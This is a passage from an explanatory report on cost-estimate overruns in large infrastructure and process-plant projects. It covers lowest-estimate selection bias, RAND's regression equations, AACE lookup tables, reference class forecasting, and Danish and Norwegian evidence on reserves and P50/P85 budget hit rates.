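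Flyvbjerg and colleagues regard scope growth as a symptom of underestimation, because planners know from experience that projects grow and should include the likely growth in their estimates. Some promoters leave it out on purpose and introduce the costs a slice at a time, a practice known as "salami tactics". The argument is convincing for safety measures or access roads that any such project will need. It is weaker for Rogfast's second tube, if the government had a choice about building it, because an estimator can't be expected to price a decision that the owner has not yet made.

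#### Choosing the lowest estimates

Estimates can also turn out too low even when every estimator is honest and unbiased. Suppose a government compares five possible roads, each of which would really cost $100m. The estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of $20m, and the government builds the road with the lowest estimate. The lowest of the five estimates averages about $77m, so the chosen road costs 30% more than estimated. With ten candidates, the lowest estimate averages $69m and the road costs 44% more.

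| Candidate roads | Average of the lowest estimate | Final cost above that figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100m | 0% |
| 2 | $89m | 13% |
| 5 | $77m | 30% |
| 10 | $69m | 44% |

This effect weakens the test that Flyvbjerg and colleagues used in 2002. Their sample contained only approved projects, so selection alone could make balanced errors look one-sided. The effect is strongest when estimates are roughest, which fits with cost growth being concentrated before approval. It would be weaker in practice, because governments also consider benefits and politics, and rarely choose among roads of equal cost.

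Selection explains the Swedish data less well. If it were the main cause and estimating errors were of ordinary size, the estimates for most chosen projects would rise moderately. Instead, most Swedish estimates barely changed between plans, while a few rose enormously. Selection also can't explain why the Norwegian authorities' estimates became too high after the checks began. To measure how much selection contributes, researchers would need later, more careful estimates for the projects governments rejected, and few agencies spend money on those.

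## Ranges drawn from the record of past projects

Dysert argued that an estimate is a range of possible costs, but an estimator still has to decide how wide to make the range. Experts tend to make it too narrow, and even with AACE's published spreads the estimator must choose among many ranges. A company that has kept its old estimates and final costs can look up how far off similar estimates were. Some estimators fit an equation to those errors and use it to predict the error in a new estimate from the project's features. Others add enough to the new estimate to cover a chosen share of the past overruns.

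### RAND's equation

Merrow and colleagues fitted their first equation to the 106 estimates from their 40 plants:

cost ratio = 1.182 − 0.00336 × N − 0.0207 × I − 0.0671 × D

The cost ratio is the estimate divided by the final cost. N is the percentage of the estimated cost that is for process steps nobody has used commercially. I is a rating of the trouble with impurities during development, from 0 for none to 5 for a major problem. D is a rating of how fully the project is defined, from 2 for the fullest definition to 8 for none.

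To find D, the estimator first scores the engineering from 1 (a finished design specification) to 4 (a screening study). The estimator then scores four kinds of site information from 1 (completed work) to 4 (not used in the estimate): the plant's layout, the soil and water conditions, the environmental requirements, and the health and safety requirements. D is the engineering score plus the average of the four site scores.

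If half of a plant's cost is in unproven steps, the impurity rating is 3 and the definition score is 7, the ratio of estimated to final cost is 1.182 − 0.168 − 0.062 − 0.470, or 0.48, so the plant will probably cost about 2.1 times its estimate. For a proven process with no impurity trouble and a definition score of 4, the ratio is 0.91 and the final cost is about 1.1 times the estimate. Improving the definition score from 7 to 4 raises the ratio by 0.20, as much as replacing unproven steps worth 60% of the plant's cost with proven ones.

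The three features explain 73% of the variation in the ratios. The equation's standard error is 0.102, so the actual ratios typically differed from the predicted ones by about ten percentage points. For the novel plant, one standard error either way gives a final cost between 1.7 and 2.6 times the estimate. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 80% interval is 1.6 to 2.8 times the estimate for the novel plant, and from 4% below the estimate to 28% above it for the proven plant.

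The owner of the solvent plant could have applied the equation to its $180m estimate. Suppose the new reactor, which accounts for 10% of the cost, counts as unproven because nobody has run one of that size. Suppose also that the definition score is 4 and there is no impurity trouble. The equation then gives a ratio of 0.88, which puts the P50 at about $204m and the 80% interval at $178m to $240m.

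### The fuller model

The researchers then added three more features, which raised the explained variation to 83% and cut the standard error to 0.083:

cost ratio = 1.122 − 0.00297 × N − 0.0213 × I − 0.0114 × S + 0.00111 × C − d × D

S is the number of linked process steps. C is the percentage of three items that the estimate includes: land, the initial stock of parts and catalysts, and the cost of staff before the plant opens. Merrow and colleagues had a checklist of more than 20 such items, and only these three helped to predict the error. They suspected that the three indicate how thorough the estimate is overall.

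The multiplier d is 0.0401 if the process has worked at commercial scale or close to it, and 0.0636 if it is still in research. Suppose the novel plant above has six steps and its estimate includes one of the three items. If the process is still in research, the ratio is 0.43 and the plant will cost about 2.3 times its estimate. If a large demonstration unit has already worked, the ratio is 0.60 and the multiple falls to 1.7. The simpler equation gives a multiple of 2.1 in both cases.

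The fuller model's predictions came within five percentage points of the actual ratio for 47% of the estimates and within ten points for 83%, and none missed by more than 17. But the researchers had fitted the model to these same estimates, after trying many other features, so its predictions for a new plant would probably be less accurate. The 106 estimates are also not all independent, because some plants supplied as many as five.

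Merrow and colleagues warned of the first of these problems. They expected larger errors on plants outside the sample and advised companies to fit a similar equation to their own projects. They also noticed that some companies had already begun to add contingency because of the research. A reviewer who applied the equation without knowing this would correct the estimate twice.

The straight-line form causes problems at the extremes. For a plant with the worst possible score on all three features, the first equation gives a ratio of 0.21, meaning a final cost nearly five times the estimate, and the top of the 80% interval is about 13 times the estimate. RAND had only seven estimates from the research stage to fit that end of the line.

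### Hackney's ratings and AACE's tables

John Hackney, the cost engineer who advised RAND, had published his own rating model in 1965. According to Hollmann, Hackney built it from projects in his own experience. The estimator rates many systemic risks and derives a contingency from the ratings. The model requires much more detail than RAND's equations, and this may help a team notice gaps in its plans, but one engineer's projects are a narrow base. AACE provides working spreadsheets of both models.

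Hollmann's shortcut sets the P10 half the contingency below the base estimate and the P90 three times the contingency above it. The user looks up the contingency by estimate class, plant complexity and the share of the plant's cost in new technology, in a table based on a model Hollmann derived himself. If the table gave the solvent plant a contingency of 20%, its $160m base estimate would become an average of $192m with an 80% interval of $144m to $256m. Doubling the contingency doubles the width of the range, whereas line-item ranging tends to give every project the same range. At Class 5 Hollmann uses the table alone, because nobody yet knows which project-specific risks to add to it.

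AACE International (2022) has turned the idea into a guideline, 119R-21. AACE International's *NEW RP* announced it and listed Hollmann as the main contributor. The guideline gives "predetermined" ranges and contingencies, calculated by running a validated equation over many combinations of risks, so the user only has to find the right cell in a table. The example tables use RAND's model and cover the systemic risks of single projects in any industry that involves engineering and construction. Companies may substitute another validated model or adjust the tables to their own experience.

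The table below shows how this works, using RAND's first equation with an impurity rating of 2. The figures are illustrative and are not AACE's. Each cell gives the median overrun on the estimate, with the 80% interval in brackets.

| Definition score | No unproven technology | 25% of cost unproven | 50% of cost unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (none) | +65% (+36% to +111%) | +92% (+54% to +156%) | +129% (+76% to +227%) |
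| 6 | +35% (+15% to +64%) | +53% (+27% to +91%) | +75% (+43% to +127%) |
| 4 | +15% (0% to +35%) | +27% (+9% to +52%) | +42% (+20% to +74%) |
| 2 (fullest) | −1% (−12% to +14%) | +8% (−5% to +26%) | +19% (+3% to +41%) |

The ranges get narrower down each column, as AACE's class ranges do, but their centres also shift. With no project definition, even the low end of the range is well above the estimate. An owner can also see the benefit of more design work. For example, when a quarter of the cost is unproven, improving the score from 6 to 4 halves the median overrun.

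A lookup table could encourage people to return to the fixed ranges that AACE gave up. To prevent this, the guideline describes the tables as a minimum and allows them only where a fuller analysis is impractical, such as early in a project or for a small one.

### Reference class forecasting

RAND's equations need detailed ratings of each plant, but reference class forecasting needs only the estimates and final costs of comparable projects. It applies Kahneman and Lovallo's outside view, which judges a project by what happened to others like it. Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic (2010), in *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches*, credit Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI with the first comprehensive guide, in 2004, and report that the British Department for Transport uses the method. In outline, the estimator:

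1. chooses finished projects comparable to the new one;
2. calculates each project's overrun, in constant prices, from the same kind of estimate as the new one;
3. sorts the overruns from lowest to highest;
4. asks the owner what risk of an overrun is acceptable;
5. reads off the overrun at that point and adds it to the new estimate, as an "uplift".

Suppose the solvent company finds ten finished plants whose final costs differed from their base estimates by −8%, 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 22%, 30%, 42%, 60% and 110%. If the company accepts a 50% chance of an overrun, the uplift is 15%, because the difference was 15% or less at half the plants. Adding 15% to the $160m base estimate gives a fund of $184m. For a 20% chance, the uplift is 42% and the fund is $227m. The company must apply the uplift to the base estimate because it measured the past overruns against base estimates.

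Ten plants are too few to give a reliable 80% figure. If the new plant is a fair draw from the same group, its chance of overrunning by no more than the kth lowest of n past overruns is k / (n + 1). For the eighth lowest of ten, that chance is 8/11, or 73%. To get at least 80%, the owner needs to use the ninth, which means an uplift of 60% and a fund of $256m. The correction shrinks as the number of projects grows and hardly matters with 100.

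### Which projects are comparable

Most of the judgement goes into choosing the projects. Suppose five of the ten plants used the same process as the new one, and overran by −8%, 0%, 10%, 15% and 30%. The highest of these covers 5/6 of cases, so an owner who wants 80% would use an uplift of 30% and a fund of $208m instead of $256m. These five plants resemble the new one more closely, but their lower overruns may be luck. The other five might share its owner, size or region. No calculation can show which likeness matters most, and a manager who wants the plant approved has a reason to call the worst cases exceptional.

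Some kinds of project have no usable comparison group. *The predictive validity and performance drivers of risk-based estimating* gives nuclear plants and large desalination plants as examples of projects too rare in one country for statistics, and adds that private companies may refuse to share their costs. The paper suggests using outsiders' judgement instead, gathered through a group discussion. That may reduce optimism, but the estimator again faces the problem that experts' ranges are too narrow.

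### A comparison on Australian roads

Liu and colleagues studied an Australian state road authority that used a mixed method. Its manual set contingency limits based on the record of past projects, at 20–35% for a concept estimate and 10–20% for a detailed one. Staff had to justify any contingency outside the limits and check each estimate against historical costs. The researchers compared the authority's detailed estimates with those in two other samples, after leaving out or adjusting for projects whose scope had changed greatly.

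One set of projects came from a survey of project managers at construction companies. The researchers assumed that these companies had used the conventional method, a fixed percentage chosen from habit or intuition. The other set was 11 water projects in New South Wales, which a single team had priced by risk-based estimating. In that method, a workshop of experts gives ranges for each component and probabilities for outside events, and an analyst then simulates the total cost.

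In the table, a negative error means the project finished under its estimate. The last column gives the square root of the average squared error, which combines the average error and the spread.

| Estimating method | Projects | Average error | Standard deviation (points) | Combined error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road authority, limits from past projects | 36 | −9.7% | 14.5 | 17 |
| Conventional fixed percentage | 38 | +3.9% | 10.1 | 11 |
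| Risk-based estimating | 11 | −3.5% | 6.0 | 7 |

Liu and colleagues concluded that the road authority's method was more accurate than the conventional one because its projects were more likely to finish under budget. Three-quarters of them did not overrun. But the method's estimates were more scattered and, on average, further from the final costs, so "more cautious" is a better description. The researchers acknowledged that persistent underruns are also a problem, since the money could have paid for other projects.

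The comparison is weak evidence about the methods. Roads, contractors' jobs and water projects carry different risks, and the conventional sample depends on what the 41 managers who answered chose to report. All the road estimates came from the detailed stage, so the study provides no evidence about early ones. Ten of the 11 water projects finished within their estimated ranges, which is encouraging for risk-based estimating, but one careful team could account for that result.

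### Accepting past overruns

Hollmann dislikes reference class forecasting because he thinks it largely means accepting the risk of overruns. In his view, an owner who adds the historical overrun to every estimate has given up on preventing it. Process companies can do better by defining their projects properly at each checkpoint, and their need for profit restrains their optimism.

He makes a similar point about estimates built from historical averages. Suppose past jobs took between 10 and 18 hours to install a given quantity of piping. A company that wants low costs might put 10 hours in the base estimate and expect the job to end at 12. An estimator who hasn't been told to do this will tend to use the midpoint, 14. That figure assumes the usual problems will occur, though nobody has identified them, and it makes the plant less competitive.

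The objection is reasonable, but Hollmann's own figures weaken it. Large process projects overran by a median of 21%, even though the industry has both checkpoints and a profit motive. His preferred equations also come from past overruns. Their advantage over a single uplift for all plants is that they give a smaller contingency when the owner defines the project better.

Denmark's transport ministry requires a fixed reserve of 50% at the first outside check of a project and 30% at the second, or 15% for roads. Svejvig (2025), in *PROGRAM DENMARK*, presented draft figures for projects before and after this rule.

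| Projects | Number | Overran | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads, older method | 8 | 4 | +4% |
| Roads, fixed reserves | 10 | 0 | −42% |
| Railways, older method | 6 | 2 | −8% |
| Railways, fixed reserves | 12 | 1 | −24% |

Svejvig warned that these data were very early and needed much more checking. If they hold up, the builders did not spend all the money they received. An owner who spent none of a 50% reserve would finish only 33% under budget, so the reserve alone cannot explain the 42%. The base estimates may have been too high as well, or construction prices may have fallen.

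*Time consumption and finances in state construction and infrastructure projects* (2025), a wider audit by Denmark's national audit office, Rigsrevisionen, found a less dramatic pattern. It compared 101 state projects with the budgets parliament first approved. Eighteen went over budget and about 40% finished with savings. The savings came to about DKK 8bn and the overruns to DKK 4.8bn. One university building in Copenhagen accounted for more than three-quarters of the overruns. Denmark attaches no probability to its fixed reserves, so neither set of figures can be used to test whether a stated probability was accurate.

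### Norway's test of stated probabilities

Norway has the records for such a test. Before parliament votes on a large state project, outside consultants check its cost estimate, which is a probability distribution. The project receives a target at the P50, and the ministry or agency above it holds the money between that target and the total budget (Welde 2025, *In search of success*). The review costs about €0.23m on average and takes 195 days.

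According to the Norwegian government's *The State Project Model*, the budget is normally the P85 cost estimate, less the savings from a list of cuts that the project could make. The chance of staying within budget is therefore slightly below 85%.

The Concept research programme in Trondheim, which the finance ministry funds, collects the results. Klakegg (2025), in *State of Norwegian Projects*, reported on 94 projects, and Volden (2025), in *Nytt fra Concept-programmet*, reported on 111, with some projects in both groups.

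| Figure set before approval | Promised chance of staying within it | 94 projects | 111 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 50% | 41% | 42% |
| Budget | just under 85% | 74% | 73% |

These hit rates are much closer to the promised rates than those of most experts. The approval estimates in Flyvbjerg's international sample were far worse, with in effect a 14% chance of not being exceeded. Outside review probably helped, since Odeck and colleagues found that the consultants' estimates were more accurate than the road authorities' own.

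Projects still stay within budget less often than intended, and bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If each budget had an 85% chance of being enough, about 17 of 111 projects should have overrun, but about 30 did. If the projects were independent, chance alone would produce that many overruns about once in a thousand times. They are not fully independent, because a rise in construction prices affects many at once. Fewer projects than expected also met their target, but that could be luck, since chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight.

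Klakegg's averages give a rough check on whether the ranges were wide enough. Final costs averaged 4.4% above the target (P50) and 4.8% below the budget (P85), so the budget was about 10% above the target. On a bell curve, that gap implies a standard deviation of about 9%. The observed hit rates fit a curve centred two or three per cent above the target, with a standard deviation of about 11%. The stated ranges were therefore too narrow by about a fifth. Braxton and Coleman would make a much larger correction, widening an expert's range by a factor of 2.5.

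Norway's figures may soon look worse. Volden describes the trend as negative, and *Cost and schedule performance in large government projects* (2024) warns about big projects still under construction, which the count of finished projects leaves out. Welde lists four with large overruns:

| Project under way | Approximate size | Overrun so far |
|---|---|---|
| Rogfast undersea tunnel | €2.2bn | 19% |
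| Life Science Building | €1.1bn | 84% |
| E8 road, Sørbotn–Laukslett | €340m | 37% |
| Viking Age Museum | €330m | 41% |

Smaller or simpler work may be doing better. Statsbygg, the state's building agency, reported that 15 of its 16 building projects completed in 2025 finished at or under budget. If each project had an 85% chance of staying within budget, at least 15 would do so more than a quarter of the time, so the result is consistent with that chance. But the largest saving, more than NOK 2bn on the first stage of Oslo's new government quarter, came after politicians had moved part of the work to a later stage.

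All these tests use estimates from the end of planning, after most of the growth in Norwegian costs has happened. A reliable P50 at the time of the vote does not show that anyone could have set one when the project was first proposed.

The width of the ranges also did not show which projects were riskier. *Evaluation of Probabilistic Project Cost Estimates* (2021) examined 69 large Norwegian projects and found accurate, unbiased P50 estimates and reasonably well-calibrated intervals, but costs did not prove more uncertain on projects with wider intervals. Jørgensen had found the same with software maintenance tasks. An owner who gave every project the same range, taken from the record, would have known about as much about which projects were risky.

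That result need not contradict RAND's findings, because RAND's equation mainly predicts how far an estimate is too low. The Norwegian projects had also all finished planning when their costs were estimated, and probably few relied on untried technology. The features that best distinguished good estimates from bad ones in RAND's sample may have varied too little among the Norwegian projects to affect the ranges. Estimates from the concept stage, when projects differ more in how well they are understood, would be a better test of the analysts' ranges.
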